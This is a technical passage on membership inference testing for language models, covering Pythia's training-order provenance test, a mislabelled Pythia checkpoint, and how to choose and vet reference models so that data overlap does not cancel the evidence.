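The public training order can also be used to check whether a Pythia model trained on the data its name suggests. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for developers who suspect that someone else's model derives from theirs. The test relies on the fact that language models tend to retain recent training text better than older text. A model that came from a particular run should therefore give slightly higher probabilities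 to sequences from late in that run.

The tester draws a random sample of training sequences and notes the step at which each occurred. The tester then computes the usual difference in log-likelihood for each sequence, with the model being checked as the target. The test statistic is the Spearman correlation between these differences and the step numbers. Spearman correlation ranks both sets of numbers and measures how well the rankings agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. If five sequences, in training order, have differences that rank second, first, third, fifth and fourth from the bottom, the correlation is 0.8.

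Real correlations are much smaller, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many sequences. Kuditipudi and colleagues used 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens each for the Pythia models.

The test is valid because the developer shuffled the data, which makes every ordering of the sequences equally likely. The scores of a model from an unrelated run don't depend on which ordering was used, so they are as likely to fall with the step number as to rise. A tester could estimate the p-value by shuffling the step numbers thousands of times and calculating the proportion of shuffles that produce a correlation at least as large as the observed one. Kuditipudi and colleagues use a standard formula instead, which is much faster and can handle extremely small p-values.

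Differences in difficulty add noise but don't bias the result, because an easy text is equally likely to fall anywhere in the training order. It also doesn't matter if an unrelated model trained on exactly the same documents in a different order. The random identifiers that Zhang, Das and colleagues accept as evidence of membership work for the same reason, since in both cases the tester knows how the labels were randomly assigned. However, the training-order test shows only whether a model depends on a particular training run, not whether an individual text was a member.

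The test doesn't require a reference, but using one cut the number of queries needed about tenfold. A model of similar capability from the same family worked best. A poor reference only weakens the test, provided its training was independent of the order being tested.

The results were as expected for models with known histories. The 12-billion-parameter standard model matched the standard order with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁴. Four OLMo models and Meta's Llama 3 8B, none of which came from a Pythia run, had p-values above 0.1 for both Pythia orders.

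Biderman and colleagues had earlier concluded that training order has little effect on memorisation. They gave a model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and checked whether it reproduced the next 32 exactly. The sequences it could reproduce were spread evenly over the training run. The two results are compatible because few sequences can be reproduced exactly. A slight rise in the likelihood of later sequences can be detectable across 100,000 of them without changing which ones the model can reproduce.

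### The mislabelled 2.8B model

One of the models Kuditipudi and colleagues tested did not match its documentation. The repository for EleutherAI's *pythia-2.8b-deduped* (2023) lists the deduplicated Pile as its training data. These are the p-values for that model and some of its relatives:

| Model | Standard order | Deduplicated order |
|---|---|---|
| pythia-2.8b | 5 × 10⁻⁶² | 0.35 |
| **pythia-2.8b-deduped** | **1 × 10⁻⁶⁰** | **0.91** |
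| pythia-2.8b-deduped-v0 | 0.73 | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁹ |
| pythia-1.4b-deduped | 0.96 | 5 × 10⁻²³ |
| pythia-12b-deduped | 0.93 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵⁸ |

The model matches the standard order and shows no sign of the deduplicated one. With 100,000 sequences, a correlation of only about 0.05 gives a p-value near 10⁻⁶⁰, but chance would essentially never produce a correlation that large. The p-value of 0.91 for the deduplicated order is informative because the same test easily detected that order in the other deduplicated models, including a smaller one. Without that check it would mean little, since a weak test can miss a real connection. Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that EleutherAI probably trained this model on the standard Pile.

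*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* describes a later investigation, done with help from EleutherAI staff, that reached the same conclusion. The investigator started from the model's untrained checkpoint, repeated the beginning of its training on each version of the Pile, and compared the resulting weights with the published ones. Training on the standard Pile came closer in every setup that tried both, with a distance of 2.36 against 2.63 in the most faithful one. The gap is small, and none of the runs reproduced the published weights exactly. In a control using the 70-million-parameter deduplicated model, the deduplicated Pile came closer, as expected. The investigator called the evidence "convincing but not conclusive", but together with the order test, it leaves little doubt.

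The investigation also found that the files published as pythia-2.8b, the standard model, were corrupt. Some were exact copies of the "deduped" model's checkpoints, and the rest were nearly identical to its final version. This would explain why the first two rows of the table are so similar. Anyone who compared those two downloads to measure the effect of deduplication may have compared a model with a near copy of itself. Averaging the two as references would add almost nothing over using one.

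The wrong label also matters to a tester who uses the deduplicated record to decide what the reference was trained on. That record might show that a document occurred once, late in the run, when the model had trained on several copies much earlier. The tester might then choose an earlier checkpoint to avoid the document, even though that checkpoint had already been trained on it.

EleutherAI was correcting the corrupt files when the account appeared, so the same name may refer to different weights depending on the download date. For a deduplicated model of this size, EleutherAI's *pythia-2.8b-deduped-v0* is the safer choice because it passed the order test. For any other Pythia model, a tester should record the exact version and checksum of the weights, since knowing that they came from the default download may not be enough to identify them. Pythia Paths found that the default and "step143000"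 versions of the 70-million-parameter deduplicated model matched in one file format but not in another, although they should be identical.

The order test is also worth running because it takes little compute. Kuditipudi and colleagues scored a million 64-token sequences with a model of roughly 7 billion parameters in about 75 minutes on one A100 graphics processor. At that rate, 100,000 sequences take about eight minutes per model, once the tester has the training data.

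### Other models with public training data

The alternatives closest to Pythia in design are EleutherAI's older models (GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B) and the Allen Institute's OLMo models.

| Family | Training data | Text ends | Saved checkpoints | Repeat runs | Tokeniser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14M to 12B | The Pile, standard or deduplicated | 2020 | 154 per model | Ten seeds at five small sizes | GPT-NeoX-20B's |
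| GPT-Neo family, 125M to 20B | Slightly different versions of the Pile | 2020 | At least 30 per model | None | GPT-2's, except for the 20B model |
| OLMo 2, 1B to 32B | OLMo-Mix, then a smaller final mix | 2023 | Hundreds for the main sizes | Three versions of the final 50 billion tokens at 1B and 7B | Based on GPT-4's |

The GPT-Neo family adds little for most testers. Its models trained on the same kind of text as Pythia but in different orders, so comparisons between sizes are less controlled. OLMo 2 is a better match for recent targets because it trained on newer text and far more of it. Its repeat runs differ only in how the Allen Institute shuffled the last 50 billion tokens, so they are much closer to one another than two Pythia seeds are. Its successor, Olmo 3, uses a newer dataset, Dolma 3.

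Two other releases suit narrower purposes. The Hubble models, with 1 or 8 billion parameters, come in matched versions with and without deliberately inserted passages. For those passages, the version without them is close to an exact counterfactual. The Comma models, with 7 billion parameters, were trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. They are attractive references for tests on copyrighted books because their developers tried to exclude such books, although quotations and mislabelled copies can still get into the training data.

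## Which public model to use, and how large

A small reference model retains little of any one training text, so it does limited harm if it was trained on the text under test. But it also predicts difficult text poorly, so a more capable target may look as if it was trained on that text. A large model's score reflects the difficulty of the text more closely. But if the large model was also trained on the text, it may have memorised it much as the target did, and subtracting its score then removes part of the evidence.

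### Two sources of error

The reference is a substitute for the exact counterfactual, and the difference in log-likelihood (L, averaged per token) splits accordingly:

L(target) − L(reference) = [L(target) − L(counterfactual)] + [L(counterfactual) − L(reference)].

The first bracket is the effect of training on the text, and the second is the error from using the wrong model. This error harms the test only if it varies between texts. A constant error would raise the scores of members and non-members equally, and the threshold would rise with them because the tester sets it on known non-members.

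Suppose a target trained on a contract but not on a news article, and this raised the contract's log-likelihood by 0.022 per token, the effect Banaei and colleagues measured for one exposure. If a small reference's log-likelihood is lower than the counterfactual's by 0.25 on the contract and 0.40 on the article, the scores are 0.272 and 0.400, so the article looks like the member. If a larger reference's is lower by only 0.04 and 0.05, the scores are 0.062 and 0.050, which is the correct order. If the larger reference had also trained on the contract and gained the same 0.022, the contract's score would drop to 0.040, below the article's 0.050, and the order would be wrong again.

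How closely the reference model must match the target therefore depends on how strongly the text affected the target. Carlini and colleagues got good results with GPT-2 Small as the reference because they were looking for passages that GPT-2 XL had memorised well enough to generate. A tester looking for the effect of a single exposure needs a much closer match.

A small reference model is useful only as protection in case the reference trained on the text being tested or a near copy. If the tester has established that it didn't, a smaller model has no advantage except that it takes less compute to run.

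### Eight references for the same targets

In 2024, Duan and colleagues compared eight reference models on the same texts. Their targets were five Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on the deduplicated Pile and taken at the checkpoint closest to one full pass through the data. For each of several sources in the Pile, they drew 1,000 members from the training portion and 1,000 non-members from the test portion. They used documents of more than 100 words and kept at most the first 200 words of each. They dropped any non-member if more than 80% of its 13-word sequences occurred in the training data.

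The references included GPT-2 Small and DistilGPT2, a smaller model trained to imitate it. OPT and LLaMA come from Meta, StableLM from Stability AI, and SILO from a project that trained on permissively licensed text. These are the AUCs for the 12-billion-parameter target:

| Reference | Parameters | Wikipedia | Web pages | PubMed Central | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain loss) | – | 0.516 | 0.516 | 0.506 | 0.527 |
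| DistilGPT2 | 82M | 0.510 | 0.525 | 0.498 | 0.538 |
| GPT-2 Small | 124M | 0.514 | 0.548 | 0.504 | 0.546 |
| OPT | 1.3B | 0.522 | 0.555 | 0.523 | 0.541 |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3B | 0.528 | 0.538 | 0.531 | 0.555 |
| Pythia | 1.4B | 0.517 | 0.555 | 0.533 | **0.581** |
| SILO | 1.4B | 0.529 | 0.541 | 0.524 | 0.540 |
| StableLM | 3B | **0.579** | **0.582** | **0.559** | 0.555 |
| LLaMA | 7B | 0.546 | 0.545 | 0.538 | 0.538 |

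With 1,000 texts on each side, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.013, so many of the gaps in the table could be due to chance. The references all scored the same texts, which probably makes comparisons between them somewhat more precise. StableLM's lead on Wikipedia is large enough to take seriously, and Pythia's on arXiv may be too. StableLM also came first on Hacker News, with 0.565 against Pythia's 0.561. On the Pile's generated mathematics problems, no reference scored above 0.514.

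Even the best figure in the table, 0.582, is weak. A poor choice of reference model can remove the gain over the plain loss test, as happened with GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia.

StableLM worked best as a reference model, which is surprising because its training data overlaps heavily with the Pile. Duan and colleagues speculate that its loss on non-members comes close to the target's because it trained on over a trillion tokens, while a large target may overfit some members more than StableLM does. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and the LLaMA results count against it. LLaMA is more than twice as large and also trained on trillions of tokens, yet it did worse than StableLM on all four sources. LLaMA's different tokeniser may be part of the reason, since the study compared average losses per token.

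StableLM's success did not carry over to other targets. Against the first OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, it gave AUCs of 0.510 and 0.488 on Wikipedia. On C4, a collection of web pages, it gave 0.479 and 0.499, while plain loss gave 0.515 and 0.516. The choice of reference may not be the only cause. The OLMo models were trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, and most of the tests that Duan and colleagues tried on them performed near chance, so there may have been little to detect.

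Later researchers have had little other guidance on choosing a reference model. In *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2025) left the reference score out of their OLMo experiments because no earlier work had identified a suitable reference. In *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) used StableLM again, with Pythia and GPT-Neo as targets. They warn that an existing model can be an inaccurate reference if its training process and architecture differ from the target's.

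Their results also show how a benchmark can mislead someone choosing a reference. On arXiv papers, with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia target, the StableLM comparison identified 5.9% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, while plain loss identified 14.9%. But the non-members in that experiment shared few word sequences with the training data, so they were unusual texts and probably harder for any model to predict. That difference in difficulty helps plain loss separate members from non-members, whereas a good reference largely cancels it out. When Chang and colleagues used non-members with more ordinary overlap, plain loss identified only 0.5% of members, which is no better than guessing.

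### A reference larger than the target

Duan and colleagues' figures also show what happens when the reference has memorised more than the target. Pythia-1.4B had trained on most of the same documents as all the targets. (The paper leaves unclear whether this was the standard or the deduplicated version.) These are its AUCs as a reference, leaving out the mislabelled 2.8B target:

| Target | Wikipedia | arXiv | Hacker News |
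|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.480 | 0.472 | 0.466 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.476 | 0.484 | 0.483 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.501 | 0.554 | 0.542 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.517 | 0.581 | 0.561 |

For the 160M target, the AUC was below 0.5 on five of the six sources, probably because the larger reference retained more of the members than the target did, so subtracting its score pushed members below non-members. The pattern was the same on arXiv with GPT-Neo as the reference, which also trained on the Pile. The AUC there rose from 0.480 for the smallest target to 0.555 for the largest. With GPT-2 Small, which trained on a separate collection of web pages, the AUC on arXiv was above 0.5 for every target.

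A reference model that trained on the text should be much smaller than the target, but the comparison may still fail. On Wikipedia, using Pythia-1.4B as the reference gave results close to chance for a target nearly nine times its size.

### Pythia sizes compared

Kuditipudi and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on how well reference models of each size track difficulty. They ran their training-order test on pythia-6.9b-deduped with a range of references, using 20 million tokens of the target's training data. A smaller p-value means the reference removed more of the variation in difficulty. The last column converts each p-value into the number of standard errors by which the correlation exceeds zero, assuming a one-sided test.

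| Reference | p-value | Standard errors above zero |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.8 |
| Pythia-160M | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 |
| Pythia-1B | 7.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8.1 × 10⁻¹² | 6.7 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 7.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8.0 × 10⁻²⁰ | 9.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.9 × 10⁻³ | 2.4 |

Each increase in model size strengthened the evidence. The number of standard errors grows with the square root of the amount of text, so Pythia-160M would need about nine times as much text as Pythia-6.9B to give equally strong evidence. This is consistent with the shorter runs, in which Pythia-6.9B gave a p-value of 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ with only 4 million tokens, stronger evidence than Pythia-160M gave with 20 million.

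Llama 3 8B is far more capable than the smallest Pythia model in the table, but it did worse. In a separate experiment, Kuditipudi and colleagues measured how often two models' outputs matched on prompts from the Pile. The standard and deduplicated versions of Pythia-1.4B had a similarity score of 0.80. Ten models from other developers, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, scored between 0.49 and 0.65 against Pythia-1.4B.

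These results only partly apply to membership tests. The Pythia references in the table trained on nearly all the same documents as the target, which does little harm in a test of training order because they trained in a different order.

In a membership test, anything the reference model had memorised from the documents being tested would directly reduce the score. Pythia-6.9B was the best reference in the table, but it would be a very poor one for testing whether pythia-6.9b-deduped had trained on a particular Pile document. Both models would usually have trained on the members and neither on the non-members, so most of the effect of membership on the score would cancel. The table is good evidence that larger models of the same family track text difficulty better, but it doesn't measure how much their own memorisation would weaken a membership test.

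### Averaging several references

Averaging the scores from several reference models avoids having to pick one, but it worked poorly for Duan and colleagues. This may be because mismatched tokenisers put the scores in different units, though averaging can also fail when every score is in the same unit.

Averaging reference models reduces their errors when those errors are independent and similar in size. Suppose one reference has errors whose standard deviation across texts is 0.05 nats per token, and another has independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.20. The errors of their average have a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.20²)/2, or about 0.10, which is twice that of the better reference alone. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that the references share. If every reference predicts source code worse than the target does, so will their average.

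Kuditipudi and colleagues averaged eleven Pythia models and got a p-value of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, weaker evidence than Pythia-1B gave alone. This is a poor test of averaging, though, because five of the eleven were labelled "deduped" and at least four of those had seen their training data in the same order as the target. Including them cancelled some of the effect that the test measures. Averaging three Llama models made little difference. With 20 million tokens, the p-value was 3.9 × 10⁻³, compared with 7.9 × 10⁻³ for Llama 3 8B alone, and with 12 million tokens the average was slightly worse.

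More references do help when a researcher trains them for the purpose. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that the likelihood-ratio test LiRA improved as the number of reference models grew. Models trained in the same way on similar data have errors of similar size, and much of the error comes from the random choice of training texts, so averaging across the models can reduce it. A handful of public models from different developers doesn't have this advantage.

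### Pythia as a reference for newer models

Pythia is the target in most of this evidence. Testers now more often want to use it as the reference for a newer model, but no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how well that works for pretraining data.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*. They trained Pythia-2.8B further on small datasets and tried to identify the texts they had used. The original Pythia-2.8B is the natural reference, but they also tried the 160M, 1.4B and 6.9B models. The ratio of losses gave an AUC of 0.703 with the original model as the reference and 0.692 with Pythia-1.4B, so halving the reference's size lowered the AUC by only 0.011. But the reference came from the target's own family, and further training on a small dataset leaves strong traces, so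 a newer target from another developer could give a very different result.

Much of a score can come from something other than membership. In one of the study's experiments, Chen, Du and colleagues trained the model for three passes over 10,000 texts. Log-likelihood rose by an average of 0.393 per token on those texts and by 0.331 on unseen texts from the same source. About 84% of the gain on the training texts therefore came from learning that kind of text. A newer model's training data differs almost entirely from Pythia's, so this part of the score could be larger and would vary more between kinds of text.

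For fine-tuned targets, the original model is usually the best choice. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) examines models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. It compares the original model with references made by fine-tuning other pretrained models on similar news articles or on text generated by the target. These references were generally less effective, and for the Min-K%++ score, using another model as the reference lowered the AUC. Some other scores improved with any reference, by 0.067 to 0.127 for Llama 2. The original model is useful only for questions about the fine-tuning data, because both models share the earlier training data.

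The newest benchmarks don't help in choosing a reference model. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 tests on OLMo 2 models with closely matched members and non-members, but none used an independently trained reference model. The highest average AUC was 0.68, and the zlib score, which needs no second model, matched it. Before relying on a reference model, a tester should therefore check that it does better than zlib on texts whose membership is known.

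Shi and colleagues also examined two newer small models that could serve as references. The training data of SmolLM2-1.7B is public, so a tester can search it for the text. DCLM-Baseline-1B was trained entirely on data that OLMo 2 also used, so the two models were trained on similar kinds of text, but probably also on many of the same documents. Both small models are probably closer to current models than Pythia is, but they too seem to be untested as references.

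### How to choose

The evidence supports a fairly simple order of preference:

1. **For fine-tuning data, use the original model.** It differs from the target only by the fine-tuning. Both studies of fine-tuned models support this choice.
2. **For pretraining data, first exclude models that trained on the text.** Overlap reduces the score directly, and the results for small Pythia targets show that it can even reverse the ranking. StableLM's success shows that an overlapping reference sometimes works, but nobody has found a way to predict when.
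3. **Among the rest, prefer the model most like the target, then the largest up to about the target's size.** Family comes first because Llama 3 8B did worse than a Pythia model a fiftieth of its size. Without a relative of the target, look for the same tokeniser and a similar mix of training text.
4. **If every candidate trained on the text, use one much smaller than the target.** A high score may still mean something, but a low score is not evidence that the text was absent from the target's training data.
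5. **Use one main reference.** A second one is more useful as a separate check than as part of an average, because a large disagreement shows that the result depends on the choice of model.

Among the Pythia models, the 6.9B or 12B is the better starting point if the text is absent from the Pile and the target is at least that large. Their weights take up about 14 and 24 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, compared with 3 for the 1.4B model. Using a small Pythia model by default to guard against memorisation reduces accuracy and has no benefit when the text isn't in the Pile. The evidence for preferring a larger model comes from tests within the Pythia family, so a tester with a newer target should check that it holds on texts whose membership is known.

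The tester should choose the reference model using one set of texts whose membership is known, and measure performance on another. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the best of eight useless references would have an average AUC of about 0.518 if their errors were independent. That is higher than several of the real results on Wikipedia.

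## When the reference model has already seen the test text

A reference score should compare the target with a model that never trained on the text. *TRAP* (2026) describes the reference's role this way, and *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) states it as a formal condition: if the target didn't train on the text, it should not differ systematically from reference models that didn't either. If the reference did train on the text, the score measures only how much more the target learned from it than the reference did.

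### How the evidence cancels

Suppose that two models give a text a log-likelihood of −2.50 nats per token before either has trained on it, and that training on it adds 0.05. There are four possible outcomes:

| Which model trained on the text | Target | Reference | Score (target − reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2.50 | −2.50 | 0 |
| Target only | −2.45 | −2.50 | 0.05 |
| Both | −2.45 | −2.45 | 0 |
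| Reference only | −2.50 | −2.45 | −0.05 |

A member that both models trained on gets the same score as a non-member that neither trained on, so no threshold can separate them.

Overlap can also cause false accusations. If the reference trained on the known non-members that a tester uses to set the threshold, their scores are near −0.05 and the threshold ends up too low. A candidate that neither model trained on scores 0 and may then be flagged. But if the reference trained on all the members and all the non-members, every score falls by the same amount and the gap between the groups stays the same. The damage therefore depends on whether overlap is more common in one group than in the other. It is usually more common among members, because developers draw on the same public collections and leave out the same held-out samples.

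A small reference may retain less of the text than the target does. If training on a text raises the target's log-likelihood by 0.05 but the reference's by only 0.01, the text still scores 0.04. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) estimated how much the Pythia models retain by measuring how the log-likelihood of training sequences changed after a model trained on them, then subtracting the change in held-out sequences over the same steps. Larger models retained more, and for longer, while the 70-million-parameter model showed no lasting memorisation. Recent batches had the strongest effect, and by the end of the first pass through the data many earlier ones had no detectable effect. These results are averages over many sequences, so a small model may still have memorised a particular text, especially one that occurred many times.

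The score can turn negative if the reference trained on more copies of a text than the target did. When Banaei and colleagues inserted repeated copies of arXiv papers into the training data, the gain grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. It was 0.023 nats per token for one copy, 0.080 for four, 0.159 for eight and 0.726 for 32. If the target trained on a paper once and a similar reference trained on it eight times, the score would be about −0.14, and the paper would look less like a member than a text that neither model had seen. The standard Pythia models can have this problem on Wikipedia, which occurs three times in one pass through their training data.

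### A probable example on Hacker News

Duan and colleagues compared eight reference models, and one of them, SILO, gave results well below chance on a single source, Hacker News discussions. The AUC there was 0.398 for the smallest Pythia target in the comparison and 0.453 for the largest, which is still more than three standard errors below 0.5. The other seven references gave AUCs between 0.533 and 0.565 for the largest target.

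SILO's training data is a likely explanation. Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, took their Hacker News text from the Pile and removed documents that overlapped with the Pile's validation and test sets. Duan and colleagues took their non-members from that test set, so SILO had probably trained on the members but not the non-members.

SILO had probably also trained on the members more often than the targets had. The targets had made about one pass through the deduplicated Pile, while SILO processed 350 billion tokens from a collection of 228 billion. Its developers tripled the weight of data that made up less than 5% of the collection, including Hacker News and the Ubuntu chat logs, which together made up under 3%. If SILO gained more from the members than the targets did, subtracting its score from the targets' scores would push members below non-members.

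This explanation is an inference, but other details fit it. The AUC rises with the size of the target, as it should if larger targets retain more. SILO uses Pythia's tokeniser, so a mismatch in tokens can't be the cause. OPT, GPT-Neo and Pythia-1.4B had also trained on Hacker News text from the Pile, and they gave AUCs of 0.545 to 0.561 for the largest target. This suggests that overlap alone was not enough and that repetition mattered.

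One result, on mathematics problems, fits less well. SILO had also trained on the Pile's mathematics problems, yet with SILO as the reference model, the AUC for the largest target was 0.485, almost the same as the 0.487 with GPT-2 Small. Duan and colleagues suspect that models rarely memorise individual problems of this kind, which consist largely of digits and symbols. That could explain why this result differs from the others.

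The overlap explanation is fairly easy to test, because Min and colleagues also trained a SILO model on public-domain text alone, without Hacker News. If overlap caused the low AUC, using that model as the reference should bring the AUC back to 0.5 or above. The result would be noisier, though, because the public-domain model predicts Hacker News much worse, with a perplexity of 38.0 against 14.5.

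### Which texts are at risk

When Pythia is the reference model, the test texts most likely to have been in its training data are books in Books3, and Wikipedia articles, arXiv papers and GitHub code that existed when the Pile was assembled. The owners of many of these texts have a reason to run a test. Min and colleagues list Books3, arXiv and GitHub among the parts of the Pile whose content is mostly copyrighted or under restrictive licences.

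The reference model may also have seen older benchmarks, because copies of their questions may be on GitHub or other websites. The Pile deliberately includes one of these benchmarks, a set of mathematics problems that DeepMind released for studying mathematical reasoning in neural networks. For any other benchmark published by 2020, a tester should search for the questions and the answers separately, since a web page may contain only one of them.

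Switching to another public model often doesn't help, because its training data overlaps too. Duan and colleagues say the ideal reference model is trained on data from the same distribution as the target's but largely disjoint from it. They add that this is hard to achieve for pretraining because developers usually collect whatever they can from the web, so even datasets assembled independently share documents. Among the reference models they used, OPT was trained on several datasets from the Pile, StableLM on the Pile itself, and LLaMA on data that probably overlaps heavily with it.

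A reference model should know the style of the test text without having seen the text itself, and for some sources these two requirements conflict. There is only one English Wikipedia, and a developer who wants a model to predict it well will normally train on all of it. A reference model that knows Wikipedia's style but has not seen half its articles exists only if somebody deliberately held those articles back.

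### Searching the reference's training data

The tester should search the data that the reference actually trained on, including the known non-members as well as the candidates. Each kind of search misses something:

| Search | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact passages of about 40 words | Copies and long quotations | Passages with even one changed word or character |
| Share of short word sequences found in the corpus | Edited copies and texts assembled from quotations | Paraphrases |
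| Similarity between whole documents | Near copies | Paraphrases, and short excerpts inside long documents |

A tester should start with an exact search of the reference model's training data. Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo 2's training data for overlaps of at least 40 words and removed 156 candidates they had believed were new. The tester should search for several distinctive passages from different parts of the text, avoiding licences, reference lists and famous quotations. Trying variants of the punctuation and line breaks also helps. The Pile's arXiv papers were converted from LaTeX to Markdown, so a passage copied from a PDF may not match, particularly if it contains formulas. The converted copy can still help the reference model predict the PDF text, since Banaei and colleagues found that part of the effect carries over from LaTeX to PDF text.

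Scanning hundreds of gigabytes for every passage is slow. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) describe an index that can count a phrase of any length in a trillion-token corpus in about 20 milliseconds. The index sorts every position in the corpus by the text that begins there, which puts all the occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so the program only has to find the first and the last. It can also retrieve the documents that contain the phrase. The index takes seven bytes per token, or about 2.7 terabytes for the Pile, which has 380 billion tokens under their tokeniser. Liu, Min and colleagues released the software for building an index and, in 2024, offered a public search page that covered the Pile.

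Infini-gram matches exact sequences of tokens, so if one word in a sentence has changed, it will find only the unchanged stretches on either side. Its coverage also depends on which copy of the corpus it indexes. For some experiments, Liu, Min and colleagues indexed a version of the Pile from which they had removed documents that overlapped heavily with the held-out samples. A document missing from that index could still have been in Pythia's training data. After finding a match, the tester should check it against the Pythia model's training record, which also gives the training step at which the model saw the text.

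A short match is weak evidence that the reference model has seen the test text. Liu, Min and colleagues looked up held-out Pile text in the cleaned index of the Pile's training portion and found that, at a typical position, the preceding six tokens occurred together somewhere in it.

A more useful measure is the share of a text's word sequences that occur anywhere in the corpus. A text of m words contains m − n + 1 sequences of n consecutive words, so a 200-word text contains 194 sequences of seven words. If 63 of them occur in the corpus, its 7-gram overlap is 32.5%. Duan and colleagues computed this for held-out Pile texts. They stored the training data's sequences in a Bloom filter, a compact structure that never misses a sequence it contains but occasionally reports one that it doesn't. For Wikipedia and arXiv they also measured texts written after the Pile's data ends:

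| Source | Average 7-gram overlap, held-out Pile texts | Average 7-gram overlap, later texts |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 32.5% | 13.9% |
| arXiv | 39.3% | 20.5% to 22.7% |
| PubMed Central | 41.0% | – |
| US court opinions | 62.3% | – |
| Generated mathematics problems | 72.8% | – |
| GitHub | 76.9% | – |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 39.3% for Wikipedia as well, probably by mistake, since that is its figure for arXiv.)

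These averages are the baseline for judging a new result. An overlap of 75% is ordinary for a GitHub file, which may share its licence notice, function definitions and HTML tags with thousands of others. The same figure for an encyclopedia article is a reason to retrieve the matching documents and read them. Long runs of matching text from a single document mean the corpus probably contains a copy, while matches scattered across hundreds of documents are more likely to be stock phrases.

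### Near copies and paraphrases

A reference model can learn much of a text without training on an exact copy. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this effect on target models in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*. They chose 200 news articles that had near copies, such as syndicated versions, and trained Pythia-2.8B further on news in many separate runs, varying which articles were in the data. They set the threshold of a likelihood-ratio test so that it flagged 1% of articles when neither the articles nor their near copies were in the data. When only the near copies were in the data, the test flagged 99.7% of the articles.

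Removing duplicates from the training data didn't solve the problem. The researchers deleted near copies with a similarity above 0.80, measured as the number of distinct five-token sequences two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. After retraining, they tested articles whose remaining near copies had similarities between 0.50 and 0.70. A plain loss test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% still flagged 92% of these articles when the articles themselves were absent from the training data. A Pythia model with "deduplicated" in its name may therefore still have been trained on several versions of a text.

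When the related texts were paraphrases, the plain loss test flagged only 10% of absent articles, compared with 88% for the near copies in the main experiment. Duan and colleagues got a similar result for pretraining data by having GPT-4 rewrite members. At a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary non-members, their reference test flagged 1.7% of the rewritten arXiv papers and even smaller shares of the rewritten Wikipedia articles and Hacker News threads. The rewritten texts scored below real non-members, so the change of style probably affected the scores too. This is therefore only rough evidence that training on a text has little effect on the scores of its paraphrases.

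All these experiments concern the target model's training data. It is fairly safe to infer that near copies in the reference model's data likewise raise the reference's likelihood, which lowers the score. The effect should be smaller for pretraining, which leaves weaker traces. A tester should still search for near copies, starting with documents that share several unusual phrases with the text. Liu, Liu and colleagues used MinHash, which reduces each document to a short signature so that a program can find similar documents without comparing every pair in full.

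### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to drop the overlapping texts. The result then applies only to the texts that are left, which are likely to be newer or less widely copied than those dropped. If most of a publisher's archive was online before 2020, too few texts may remain to test.

The tester must apply the same rule to candidates and known non-members, because filtering only one group can raise the AUC. Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with a 7-gram overlap of at most 20% and did not filter the members. For the largest Pythia target on PubMed Central, the AUC rose from 0.506 to 0.780 for the plain loss test and from 0.559 to 0.595 for the reference score, although the model and the members hadn't changed. The AUC probably rose because the remaining non-members were unusual texts, as in Chang and colleagues' benchmark.

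If the tester uses an earlier checkpoint as the reference, the text can stay in the test. For example, if the training record shows that a Pythia model first trained on a short article at step 80,400, the checkpoint from step 80,000 was not trained on it. The tester must also check that no near copy occurred earlier. The drawback is that this reference is less trained and differs more from the target. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, a checkpoint from before the final training stage gave an AUC of 0.603, against 0.767 for the nearly exact counterfactual.

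This remedy works badly for books. An average Books3 book is split into about 80 sequences scattered through the run, so the first typically occurs around step 1,800 of 143,000. The last checkpoint before that, from step 1,000, has trained on only 2 billion of the 300 billion tokens. A collection of 100 short articles has the same problem if the tester wants one checkpoint that precedes them all. Using a different checkpoint for each article avoids this, but it makes the scores incomparable because later checkpoints predict most text better.

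**Using a reference model documented to exclude the kind of text being tested** avoids the overlap without weakening the reference through early stopping. SILO and the newer Comma models exclude most modern books by design. Such models fit the excluded kind of text less well. On held-out texts from Books3, the version of SILO that Duan and colleagues used had a perplexity of 18.6, compared with 12.6 for a Pythia model of similar size. The difference is 0.39 nats per token, nearly 18 times the average effect of one exposure in Banaei and colleagues' study. On out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg, which SILO trained on, the difference was 0.07 nats per token.

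If SILO is the reference and the target predicts books as well as Pythia does, a modern book would score about 0.3 higher than an old one even if the target had trained on neither. A tester using such a reference needs non-members that are also modern books, so that most of this difference affects members and non-members equally.

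## When the reference model was trained on a different kind or date of text

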